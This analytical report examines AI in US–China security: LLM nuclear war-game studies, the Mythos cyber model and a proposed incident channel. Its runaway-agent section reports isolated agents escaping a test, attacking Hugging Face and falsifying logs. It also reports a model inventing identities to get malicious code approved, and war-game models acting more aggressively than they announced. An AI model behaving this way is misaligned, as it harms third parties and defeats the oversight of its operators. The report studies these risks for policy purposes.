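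Every model chose nuclear use less than 2 per cent of the time. Threats were much more common, and the combined rate of nuclear threats and use ranged from 8 per cent for Baidu's ERNIE to 23 per cent for Z.ai's GLM. Both models are Chinese, so Jensen and colleagues don't attribute the differences to the developers' countries. Every model also advised against acquiring nuclear weapons in nearly all its answers. The discrepancy with the May figures might come from changes in the models or questions, but the August study is better evidence because its method is public.

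The models differed more clearly in how consistently they answered. The table covers the escalation scenarios.

| Model | Developer's country | Same answer all five times | Both nuclear and non-nuclear answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | United States | 47% | 17% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | United States | 72% | 13% |
| GPT-5.2 | United States | 47% | 21% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | United States | 36% | 20% |
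| DeepSeek-V3.2 | China | 25% | 42% |
| ERNIE 4.5 | China | 49% | 17% |
| GLM-4.7 | China | 31% | 34% |
| Qwen3 | China | 37% | 27% |

On average, the Chinese models gave the same answer all five times on 36 per cent of the questions, and the American models did so on 51 per cent. But four models from each country are too few for a general conclusion, and Gemini alone accounts for about half of the difference. Consistent models also aren't necessarily restrained, since Gemini was the model most likely to choose nuclear use.

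Inconsistent answers make a dangerous AI adviser hard to detect. If a model recommends a nuclear option one time in five when asked a particular question, five independent tests of that question have a 33 per cent chance of missing it. An officer who asks the same question once during a crisis could still get that recommendation.

The country receiving the advice mattered more than the wording. Averaged across the models, the rate of nuclear threats and use was 31 per cent for North Korea and 10 per cent for the United States, with China just below Britain. Adding sentences about a threat to the country's survival and a possible nuclear strike raised a model's rate by at most eight percentage points. Some of the differences between countries may be reasonable, because their nuclear policies differ. In a small check of the models' reasoning, a quarter of the answers for China mentioned its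 promise not to use nuclear weapons first.

*LLMs as Strategic Actors* (2026) compared six models with people in a simulation about the United States, China and Taiwan. Among the economic measures against China, Qwen and Claude favoured pressing allies to limit trade, while Grok favoured halving exports of semiconductor technology. This again gives little support to a simple division between Chinese and American models.

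### Longer crises and deadlines

A model that gives restrained advice in a single exchange may behave differently against an opponent. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play rival nuclear-armed leaders in 21 games totalling 329 turns. Each turn, both sides announced an intention and secretly chose an action that did not have to match it. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

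Claude used tactical nuclear weapons in 86 per cent of its games, Gemini in 79 per cent and GPT-5.2 in 64 per cent. All-out nuclear war was much rarer, and only Gemini chose it deliberately, once. None of the models chose any of the eight concessions, even when losing. The most peaceful action they took was to return to the starting position, which made up 6.9 per cent of their choices.

Claude's behaviour showed how a model could make signals harder to read. Its actions matched its announced intentions 84 per cent of the time when the stakes were low, but at intermediate levels of escalation, 70 per cent of its actions were more aggressive than it had announced. A rival that learned to trust its signals early in a crisis would therefore have underestimated how aggressively it would act later.

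GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of its open-ended games and in every game with a deadline. Payne warns that the games with deadlines also had different scenarios, so he can't isolate the effect of time pressure. Still, the result suggests that testing a model only without deadlines could miss its worst behaviour.

Payne also built accidents into the games. Occasionally the software replaced a model's chosen action with a more aggressive one, and the opponent didn't know this was a mistake. Two accidents turned GPT-5.2's decisions into all-out nuclear war, though the actions it had chosen were already extreme. Similarly, the victim in the Hoover game saw the shots but didn't know an error had caused them.

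### How far the results carry over

Both Payne's games and Jensen and colleagues' tests included GPT-5.2. It chose nuclear use less than 2 per cent of the time in the tests, but used nuclear weapons in 64 per cent of its games. Repetition explains part of the difference, since a 2 per cent risk on each of 16 turns (about the average length of a game) gives a 28 per cent risk over the whole game. The rest probably reflects the opponents, the scenarios and the pressure to win. Neither percentage can be used to predict what the model would recommend in a real headquarters.

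*AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, makes a related criticism of games in which models fight in abstract scenarios. The paper instead supplies a model with doctrine, historical cases and findings from human exercises, then uses it to explore a possible war over Taiwan in 2030. This makes the scenario more realistic but doesn't show that the model would act like a real leader. War on the Rocks, an online defence journal, has argued that war games are valuable because human players bring professional habits and attitudes to risk that they may never put into words.

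Military systems could also differ from the public models that researchers test, because they may have different instructions, classified documents, further training and several people checking the output. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) tested models from three companies with Pentagon contracts and found it plausible that some risks would survive retraining, because harmful associations are hard to remove. Finding out whether a military system has the same faults would require testing the finished system.

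The results may carry over even less well to China's command systems. Jensen and colleagues wrote all their questions in English, and they cite an earlier paper, *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), in which some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese. The paper examines whether cultural associations in a language can strengthen restraint. Chinese officers would presumably use Chinese, so even a perfect measurement of DeepSeek's advice in English might mislead American planners about Beijing.

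Test results also go out of date quickly. The Department of War wants to give its forces new models within 30 days of public release, but Jensen and colleagues' findings apply only to the versions they tested. The Pentagon would have to repeat the tests within that month or use models whose behaviour in a crisis nobody has measured. General findings are the most likely to last, for example that a model's answers vary between attempts and depend on the situation.

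### How AI could make a crisis safer

Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) suggests that AI in early warning systems could give leaders more time to decide and de-escalate, because it can analyse data faster and more fully than people. It could also make false alarms less common. In the earlier example, raising the system's accuracy from 95 to 99.9 per cent would raise the chance that an alarm was right from about 2 per cent to 50 per cent, though half of the alarms would still be false.

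Leaders also have strong reasons to keep control. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that authoritarian rulers are especially unwilling to hand over important decisions. It notes that only Xi Jinping, as chairman of the Central Military Commission, can order a Chinese nuclear launch. Xi and Biden agreed in 2024 that humans should keep control of nuclear weapons. For other weapons, a Pentagon directive requires designs that let commanders exercise appropriate human judgement over the use of force.

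This makes a machine unlikely to order a nuclear launch, but the person who gives the order could still receive bad advice. Qi argues that AI is entering the larger system of people and machines at many points, so who controls the launch isn't the hardest problem. A rule about nuclear launch authority also doesn't cover a naval defence system that fires on a ship.

Better information could still prevent some wars. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* argues that most research on military AI focuses on its risks and neglects how it could help states bargain. In Fearon's $100 game, two players who were both certain of winning could still agree on a split if software convinced each that its chances were only 50 per cent. But the software would need data about the other side's forces that governments try to hide. It might also give a state a reason to attack by showing that an attack tomorrow would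 succeed but one next month would fail.

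## Claude Mythos Preview and the fear of a sudden cyber advantage

An attack through a software flaw stops working once someone repairs the flaw, so hackers often have limited time to use it. A model that finds flaws much faster than people do could therefore give one country an advantage, though perhaps not for long. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced such a model, Claude Mythos Preview, and within months officials in Washington and Beijing were treating it as a possible weapon.

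### What Anthropic released

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes Mythos Preview as a general-purpose model that can beat all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. In a few weeks it had found thousands of flaws that the software's developers didn't know about, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Anthropic attributes these abilities to the model's general skill at programming and reasoning. If that is right, any company that makes its model better at programming will probably also make it better at hacking, even if it doesn't intend to.

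Anthropic had no safeguards that could reliably block the model's most dangerous uses, so it didn't put the model on general sale. It gave access to 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. They were to find and repair flaws in their own systems before attackers had a similar model, and Anthropic offered them up to $100 million of free use. No Chinese company was among the launch partners. By June, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. At that point Anthropic was adding about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including some in the power, water and healthcare sectors.

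### How large the jump was

The UK's AI Security Institute tested an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model succeeded 73 per cent of the time on expert-level hacking puzzles, which no model could complete before April 2025. It was also the first model to complete a 32-step simulated attack on a company network, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

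A newer version finished the attack in six of ten attempts, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May. That improvement could be luck, because with so few attempts, two equally good versions would show a difference at least this large in the newer one's favour nearly one time in five. The newer version also completed a second simulated network, built around industrial control systems, in three of ten attempts. This is better evidence of progress, since no model had done it before. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the first network in three of ten attempts, so a second American company had already matched the early version of Mythos Preview.

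The simulation leaves out much of what makes a real attack difficult. It has no active defenders, no common security software, and no penalties for setting off alarms. AISI had also already given the model access to the network and told it to attack. AISI therefore can't say whether the model could attack a well-defended system. The test also doesn't measure whether an attacker could stay hidden or predict the damage, which a government planning an attack would want to know.

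Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) separates finding flaws from writing exploits for them. It estimates that the version Anthropic's partners received was about seven months ahead of the earlier trend in writing exploits, with a 90 per cent range of three to 13 months. The case for a jump in finding flaws is weaker. Serious flaws recorded by 21 notable organisations rose to 2.4 times the 2025 level in April and 3.6 times in May, but Anthropic was also paying for much more searching. In curl, which is widely used and heavily checked software, the model found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms, though other AI tools had already checked curl and may have left little to find.

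The evidence for a jump in cyber ability is strongest for writing exploits. A rival would fear this ability most because attackers need to exploit flaws as well as find them, while defenders mainly need to find them.

### Washington's response

The day after the announcement, ASIS International noted that the Trump administration had not yet commented. The administration's relations with Anthropic were already bad. Earlier in the year, the Pentagon had labelled the company a supply chain risk, and a federal court had suspended the label.

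In June Anthropic released a successor, Mythos 5, to vetted partners, and Fable 5, a version with safeguards, for wider use. On 12 June the Commerce Department told the company to get a licence before giving any foreigner access to either model, including its own foreign employees. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls this use of export controls unprecedented. According to Fortune (2026), officials feared that users could get round the safeguards. Anthropic responded to the order by shutting off both models for everyone.

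The controls lasted 18 days. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes a letter of 26 June in which the Commerce Department allowed approved organisations to use Mythos 5 again. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reports that the department withdrew the remaining restrictions on 30 June after reassessing what it called "diversion risks".

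The decision seems to have been improvised. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs export controls, told Congress in July that other agencies had not reviewed it and that the law did not require them to, according to S&P Global (2026). TechYes relays a Semafor report that officials also feared a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos. The White House did not confirm this, and Trump's adviser David Sacks spoke only about weak safeguards, so the report is poor evidence of the motive. An observer in Beijing could still easily see an order that barred every foreigner as a plan to monopolise a weapon, even though it also covered allies and Anthropic did not officially offer Claude in China.

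### Beijing's response

Few Chinese commentators loudly doubted Anthropic's claims. ChinaTalk's *Claude Mythos* translates several reactions from April. An anonymous security researcher thought the model would mainly let unskilled people carry out attacks that used to take experts months, and agreed that defenders should get it first. Analysts at the consulting firm IDC in China worried more about Chinese organizations being left out. They argued that Anthropic's partners could fix their systems early, while Chinese banks, power companies and hospitals using the same software would stay exposed for longer.

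This complaint is partly right. When someone repairs an open-source program such as Linux, Chinese users can install the repair too. But they learn about the flaw later than the partners do, and they have no comparable tool for checking software that only China uses. Attackers can also use a published repair to locate the flaw, which makes any delay in installing it more dangerous.

Chinese companies began to build their own tools. On 24 June Zhou Hongyi, founder of the security company 360, announced a flaw-finding system he called "China's version of Mythos", and a second system to automate defence. According to The Straits Times' *China's 360 says it has developed tools to match Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), Zhou warned of "one-way transparency", in which Americans could scan Chinese systems for flaws but Chinese companies had no equivalent tool. 360 claimed that its tool had found 3,432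 flaws, of which the Chinese authorities had confirmed 105, or 3 per cent. Reuters could not verify these figures. Zhou admitted Chinese models were still 20 to 30 per cent behind in basic ability, and said 360 made up for this by using AI agents.

Zhou also compared Mythos to a nuclear weapon and said China needed an equivalent deterrent, as The Decoder's *Chinese cybersecurity firm builds AI tools to rival Mythos* reports. The comparison is weak because a missile still works after a country displays it, but showing an enemy how a hacking tool gets in helps the enemy block it. Zhou sells security software, so he benefits when people are alarmed. But he belongs to China's top political advisory body, and officials seem to share some of his fear.

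In August Bloomberg reported that officials in Beijing saw Mythos as a potential offensive weapon and resented that China couldn't use it even for ordinary purposes. The Next Web's *China champions open AI to the world* adds that the officials were drafting sanctions in case Washington acted first. Bloomberg's sources were anonymous, but a social media account linked to Chinese state television made a similar complaint publicly later that month. Deccan Chronicle's *China Rebukes Anthropic, Sets Terms for Key US-China AI Dialogue* quotes the post, which called American talk of "control" an attempt to make China accept an order partly defined by American companies.

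The sanctions would hardly have hurt Anthropic, which doesn't operate in China. So although Beijing had noticed the new capability and apparently saw it as a threat, the measures it was reportedly considering were at the lowest level of escalation. A secret cyber operation would not appear in this record.

### How the model helped to revive talks

The alarm also gave the two governments something to discuss. According to the Los Angeles Times, the first formal talks on AI between the United States and China, held in Switzerland in 2024, had gone badly. The Chinese delegation dismissed the danger of runaway AI as almost theoretical and turned the conversation to export controls. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said that he later urged the incoming Trump team to continue the dialogue, but that the team did not seem very interested.

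Sullivan said this changed within a few weeks of Mythos Preview's announcement. Before Trump's visit to China in May 2026, officials told the newspaper that alarm about the model in both capitals had prompted the two sides to quietly discuss an emergency channel for AI. The talks eventually produced a US–China incident channel.

It is hard to know how much of this was due to Mythos, since a summit gives officials a reason to look for agreements anyway. Aalok Mehta of the think tank CSIS told the newspaper that American policymakers gave almost no support to formal talks with China on governing AI. The model may have strengthened the case for a narrow emergency line without changing many minds about wider cooperation. Daniel Remler, who took part in the 2024 talks, said that many Chinese technologists were impressed by Mythos "to the point of despair". The newspaper warned that Beijing might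 try to win concessions by stressing how far behind it was.

### When China might have a comparable model

Some forecasts were less gloomy. In June Anthropic expected many other companies to have similar models within six to 12 months, or between December 2026 and June 2027. That month Tang Jie, the Z.ai co-founder who had admitted early in the year that the gap might be widening, told people to expect a Chinese equivalent before the first quarter of 2027. AISI's estimate of a four-to-seven-month lag in cyber skills would have implied a date between August and November 2026.

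Moonshot's Kimi K3, released on 16 July, averaged 17 steps on AISI's simulated network. That is much closer to the score of Claude Opus 4.6, which is about five months older, than to the score of even the early version of Mythos Preview.

Anthropic's restrictions may have slowed China down in another way. Founder Park, a Chinese business publication that ChinaTalk translates, pointed out that companies can't train on the outputs of a model they can't buy access to. American officials accused Moonshot of using this technique, called distillation, on other American models to build K3. China's Commerce Ministry flatly rejected the charge, but it also called distillation a widespread practice in both countries, according to CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*.

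Meanwhile the American models kept improving. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes the version available to vetted organisations in mid-November, which scored 76 per cent on CyScenarioBench, a test of complete attacks, compared with 37 per cent for Mythos 5 and 29 per cent for Mythos Preview. If the tasks stayed the same, a Chinese model that matched Mythos Preview in early 2027 would still be far behind the American models. But it could attack any system whose owners had not fixed the flaws that Mythos Preview could exploit.

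### An earlier attack attributed to China

Hackers who can get access to an American model don't need a Chinese one. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it called GTG-1002, and believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state, had used Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code for espionage. The group had targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broken into several. Axios' *The age of AI-powered cyberattacks is here* (2025) presents this as the first documented case of a fully automated cyberattack, but Anthropic claimed that AI had done 80 to 90 per cent of the work.

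Experts disagreed about how significant the operation was. CFR's *China’s AI-Powered Anthropic Hack Is Just the Beginning* treats it as the start of a new era in cyber warfare. TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked* reports the view that AI did much of the work but that Anthropic had played down the human role. According to PC Gamer's *Anthropic reports the first 80-90% 'AI-orchestrated' cyber espionage campaign*, Dan Tentler, who co-founded a security company, wanted to see the logs and doubted that Claude would obey hackers so readily when it often frustrated ordinary users.

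Even an exact percentage would be a poor measure of how independently the AI acted. Suppose AI carried out 900 of an operation's 1,000 steps, while people chose the targets and decided when to go ahead. AI would have done 90 per cent of the work, but the attack would still have depended on people. Without the logs, outsiders can't check the percentage or confirm that the Chinese state was responsible.

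Beijing makes similar accusations against Washington. In March 2026 a journalist asked China's foreign ministry about reports that the Pentagon was talking to AI companies about scanning Chinese power grids for flaws it could exploit in a conflict. One person familiar with the Pentagon's thinking had called this a response to what was coming out of China. Ministry spokesperson Mao Ning replied in *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson’s Remarks on the U.S. Using AI to Empower Cyberattacks* (2026) that the United States had been attacking China's critical infrastructure and preparing positions inside it since before the development of AI. She said China would protect itself "with all measures necessary". Each government can therefore describe its own intrusions as a response to the other's.

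### Why a lead in hacking is unstable

In *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, Andrew Lohn (2025) of Georgetown University considers how AI might change 48 common claims about cyber conflict, taken from a list by Jason Healey, Divyam Nandrajog and Robert Jervis. Several of the claims suggest that a lead like the one Mythos gave is unstable. According to these claims, superiority in cyberspace doesn't last, hacking tools soon stop working, and states are likely to use them in a first strike.

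Repairs give an attacker a deadline, as an example with invented numbers shows. A state has secret access to 20 enemy networks and needs at least ten for a useful attack. If the enemy closes 10 per cent of the remaining openings each month, the state can wait about six and a half months. If AI helps the enemy close 30 per cent a month, that falls to less than two months. Better defence makes the enemy safer in the end, but it also gives the attacker a reason to hurry, as in RAND's exercise about the Chinese system LING MAO.

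A state with a strong model can also look for new openings, which reduces the pressure to attack early. If it finds two a month, it can keep about 20 open indefinitely at the slower rate of repair, so it has no deadline. At the faster rate, the number falls below ten after about four months. A state is therefore most tempted to attack early when it has a large advantage now and expects the other side's defences to improve quickly.

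Espionage makes this worse because it looks like preparation for an attack. An intruder who can read a power company's files may also be able to switch off the power, and a defender who finds the intruder can't easily tell whether the aim was spying or sabotage. AI could help defenders find intruders more often. If a new tool uncovered years of intrusions in a single week, officials might mistake them for the start of an attack, especially during a crisis over Taiwan.

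### Whether cyberattacks could lead to war

Cyberattacks have rarely had the large effects that people expected. Michael Sulmeyer (2026) argues in a RAND paper, *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*, that AI could change this. He writes that attackers have struggled to predict the effects of their operations, work within rules on secrecy, and assemble enough experts. He expects AI to make cyberattacks more useful for strategic purposes mainly by easing the shortage of experts.

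AISI's simulated network gives a rough idea of how much labour AI could save. An expert who spent 20 hours on each of 500 such networks would need 10,000 hours, or about five years of full-time work. AISI gave the model up to 100 million tokens per attempt, which would have cost between $2,500 and $12,500 at Anthropic's April prices. Copies of the model could make 500 attempts at once for at most $6.25 million. This estimate is a reason to take Sulmeyer seriously, but it does not show that such a campaign would work, because real networks with active defenders would be harder to attack.

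The war in Ukraine is evidence on the other side. Many experts expected Russian cyberattacks to play a decisive part in the 2022 invasion, but their role was fairly modest, according to CNAS's *Tipping the Scales* (2025). Lohn also lists the claim that cyber conflicts have escalated within cyberspace but not yet beyond it, and mentions the idea that hacking can serve as a "pressure release valve" that would let a state retaliate without missiles.

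This record is less reassuring if AI removes the conditions that produced it. CNAS attributes the modest role of hacking in Ukraine partly to the months of planning and thousands of hours of work that sophisticated attacks require. It warns that automation could make cyberattacks more useful in an invasion and leave people less able to de-escalate. But an army that can't predict whether an attack will cut the power for an hour or a month still has good reason not to rely on it. AI may make the effects less predictable, as unintended attacks by AI agents showed in 2026.

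Defenders may gain most from AI in the long run. Anthropic hopes that wide use of such models will eventually give them a permanent advantage, because defenders can check software before anyone uses it. The curl result offers some support for this, since even a very capable model found little in code that other tools had already examined thoroughly.

But most software gets much less attention than curl. CNAS points out that running the best models is expensive, so defenders may be unable to check everything, while an attacker can concentrate on a few targets. Defenders also have more to lose from unreliable AI, because a faulty repair could shut down a hospital's computers. Anthropic says that verifying and repairing flaws is now the bottleneck. If organisations found 1,000 flaws a month and repaired 600, they would have 4,800 known but unrepaired flaws after a year.

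Neither Lohn nor CNAS predicts that AI will favour attackers or defenders overall. For the United States and China, how quickly each country fixes software flaws may matter more than the eventual balance, because the slower one will feel exposed in the meantime. Washington could reduce this fear by ensuring that Chinese maintainers of shared open-source software learn about flaws as early as American ones do. The main obstacle is probably that American intelligence agencies would then lose some of their ways into Chinese networks.

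## Runaway agents and the US–China incident channel

In 2026, AI agents broke into outside computers without orders from any government or from the companies running them. If such agents broke into a Chinese ministry's computers, Beijing might blame Washington for an attack that no American official knew about. The two governments agreed in September to set up a channel for warning each other about serious AI incidents, but they have published almost nothing about how it would work.

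### The incidents of 2026

The largest incident began as a test of hacking ability. From 11 to 13 July, OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in August that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. The US broadcaster VOA reported that the agents tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs, the records that investigators use to reconstruct an attack.

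Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), OpenAI discovered on 20 July, a week after the attack ended, that its own agents were probably responsible. For at least four days, Hugging Face knew that someone had attacked it, while OpenAI, which could have explained the attack, hadn't yet connected it to its own test. METR concluded that the attack served mainly to find out how the test's scoring software worked, a motive that an investigator looking for thieves or spies would be unlikely to guess.

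In June, during another internal exercise, an OpenAI model had entered non-public parts of Australia's Medicare Statistics Reporting Service. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had accessed individual patients' records, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Australia announced the breach at least several weeks later, after the Hugging Face attack. Neither EconoTimes nor VOA reports when the Australian government found out, which would matter more in a crisis than when the public did. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) mentions a third case, revealed in August, in which an Anthropic model invented identities and contacted real people to persuade them to approve malicious code.

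After talks with Chinese officials in September, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent blamed OpenAI's management, not the agents, for the Hugging Face attack and said that AI laboratories must answer for their own conduct, the Hong Kong newspaper 信報 (Hong Kong Economic Journal) reports in *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談*. This rule is sensible inside the United States, but Beijing might not accept it, since at least one Chinese researcher already regards companies like Anthropic as strategic infrastructure.

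### The same accident in a Chinese ministry

Suppose Chinese warships have surrounded Taiwan in a future crisis, and a swarm of American AI agents escapes from a test and gets into China's transport ministry. The agents break nothing. In the table, this imaginary attack follows the same timetable as the one on Hugging Face, on the assumption that Chinese technicians notice it on the third day.

| Day | Beijing | The American AI company | Washington |
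|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | Finds hundreds of coordinated intruders and falsified logs | Believes its test is running normally | Knows nothing |
| 6 | Accuses the United States in public | Sees no link to its test | Denies the attack while checking its own secret operations |
| 10 | Has had a week to prepare a response | Finds that its agents were probably responsible | Learns the truth, if the company reports it |

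In the first week, Beijing would see no evidence of an accident. A ministry that deals with ports and shipping is an obvious target for anyone who wants to slow an invasion, and falsified logs look like the work of an intelligence service hiding its involvement. China's foreign ministry has also said for some time that the United States is preparing positions inside Chinese infrastructure.

Washington's denial would be sincere but hard to believe. The officials who talk to Beijing don't know about every secret operation, so they would first have to ask the intelligence agencies and the military. They might then learn that an American agency was inside the same ministry for ordinary espionage. A full denial would then be a lie, and they would be reluctant to give a partial one.

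Some invented numbers show how the delay could raise the risk of retaliation. If there is a 5 per cent chance each day that Beijing retaliates while it believes Washington attacked it, the chance over the seven days from day 3 to day 10 is about 30 per cent. If the company had caught its agents two days after Beijing did, the chance would be about 10 per cent. A hotline alone would do little to reduce the extra risk, because until day 10 Washington could only tell Beijing that it wasn't responsible.

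The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes Christopher LaRoche, a researcher who raises a similar problem. If agents got into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure, he writes, it is unclear how either government would assure the other that it wasn't attacking. Chinese specialists worry about this too. A text from CISS, the security centre at Tsinghua University where Xiao works, warns that governments that deeply mistrust each other could easily mistake an AI-enabled cyber incident for intentional escalation.

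With the roles reversed, there might be nobody who could determine what happened. If a Chinese open-weight model running on a third party's computers attacked an American power company, the model's developer would probably have no record of the attack, and the Chinese government could genuinely know less about it than the victim.

### From Geneva to Shenzhen

At the two governments' first official talks on AI, in Geneva in May 2024, the Chinese side cared more about export controls than about runaway AI. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* suggests that the two sides wanted different things from the dialogue. China seemed to see it as a way to stabilise the whole relationship, much as climate talks had been, which would explain why its delegation focused on its main grievance, chip controls. The American side, led by the National Security Council and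 the State Department, treated it as a specialised discussion of AI risks.

That November, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. This was the first time the two countries' leaders had jointly set a limit on military AI. But the statement included no means of verification, and it probably didn't require either side to change its plans.

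The two governments held no further official dialogue on AI for two years, which Xiao's *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026) calls remarkable given how quickly the technology was changing. The gap ended with the Beijing summit of May 2026, soon after Claude Mythos Preview had alarmed both capitals. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) announced that Trump and Xi had agreed to talks between their governments. Bessent wanted a protocol on best practices that would keep powerful models away from non-state actors. Avcioglu's *US can hold AI talks with China* (2026) quotes him as saying such talks were possible "because we are in the lead".

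China's attitude to runaway AI has changed since Geneva. Karson Elmgren and Clarissa Koh point out in *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* that Xi has recently expressed concern about "technological loss of control". In 2025 China's national emergency plan listed AI security incidents alongside earthquakes, cyberattacks and epidemics.

Bessent had expected discussions on the protocol to begin within four to eight weeks. The first session of the new dialogue came about 18 weeks after the summit, during trade talks from 20 to 23 September. According to Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*, Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng lead both the trade talks and the AI dialogue. This gives the AI dialogue senior leadership and regular meetings, but it also means that a breakdown in bargaining over tariffs and minerals could easily stop the talks meant to prevent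 a misunderstanding over AI.

Trump and Xi endorsed the arrangement that week in Washington. The two governments then published separate texts, both of which ChinaTechNews quotes.

| | White House | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | US–China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China–US AI Dialogue |
| Status | The two countries "established" it | The two sides agreed on its establishment |
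| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Scope of the channel | "SI incidents" | "AI incidents" |
| Definition of an incident | None | None |

The most visible difference is the name. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the White House said the two sides had agreed to call AI "super intelligence". Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reports that Beijing said only that it "respects the US side's wording". The two terms probably cover the same systems, because Trump uses "super intelligence" as a replacement for "AI". But if an American official later read "super intelligence" literally, the agreement might not cover a moderately capable agent that broke into a ministry.

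More importantly, neither text defines an incident or requires anyone to report one, so a government could stay silent about a serious accident without breaking its commitments. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that the two sides also agreed to sign a separate memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces, but describes the Chinese statement as light on details.

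Bessent described some of the American expectations in a speech on 10 November, covered by The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He said the two sides would exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping people in command of them. EconoTimes reported that China's public summary listed neither subject.

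Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes hand-holding and a brief hug. *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (BigGo Finance, 2026) reports that Trump told NBC both leaders favoured "at least minimum guardrails" for AI but "didn't get into the definition" of minimum.

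The next day, Bessent claimed a larger result in an interview quoted in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He gave two versions of it in one sentence, that humans should take part in "any military decisions" that AI makes and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". An automatic system that fired on an approaching drone would break the first rule but might not break the second. Either version goes well beyond the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons. But TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how the understanding would work or how anyone would monitor it.

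The leaders' meeting was separate from the exchange that officials had promised for November. The Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網 (United Daily News) reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* that the two sides had confirmed the exchange for the 27th and were preparing it within the trade talks. It is unclear whether the exchange took place or what it produced.

### What a working channel needs

Elmgren and Koh of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American research group, propose a voluntary channel for civilian agencies to share technical information about accidents, misuse by non-state actors and stolen models. It would impose no binding commitments. They want officials to use it routinely so that it still works in an emergency.

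Governments can only share information about incidents they know of. Paul Triolo told VOA that both countries would first need domestic rules requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents. In the Hugging Face case, even a duty to report within 24 hours of discovery would have left the public with no explanation for more than a week after the attack began, because OpenAI took that long to make the discovery. Companies would also need to monitor their agents well enough to notice an escape. Elmgren and Koh concede that incident reporting is underdeveloped in both countries, but think waiting for it to mature would take too long.

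The two sides must also decide which incidents deserve a message. Triolo thinks a likely trigger is an autonomous agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan expects a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Elmgren and Koh define an incident as a discrete event that endangers life or property and needs an urgent, large-scale response. The table applies these three standards to several cases, as if each had happened in the United States or China.

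| Case | Triolo | Chan | Elmgren and Koh |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent enters a closed part of a health statistics service | Yes | No | No |
| About 700 agents attack an AI company | Yes | Probably not | Probably not |
| Agents enter a transport ministry during a crisis and break nothing | Yes | No | Doubtful |
| An agent shuts down a hospital | Yes | Yes | Probably |

Of these cases, the hypothetical attack on the transport ministry is the most likely to start a war, but standards based on harm could miss it because the danger comes from what Beijing would suspect. Triolo's trigger would catch it but could also produce so many notices that officials stopped reading them carefully. To prevent this, the two governments could report minor cases in a monthly list and reserve urgent messages for incidents that involve government networks or critical infrastructure, or that happen during a military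 crisis. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution adds that both leaders should quickly be told of any incident affecting nuclear command systems.

The channel needs someone at each end who can understand the message. A diplomat who receives a report of agents leaving a test environment may not know whether it is plausible or what to ask next. Elmgren and Koh suggest that the State Department run the American end, with support from CAISI, the government centre that tests AI models. China's foreign ministry could work with the Cyberspace Administration of China, which regulates AI and has close links to senior leaders. As of 17 November, EconoTimes could find no public statement of who would staff the channel.

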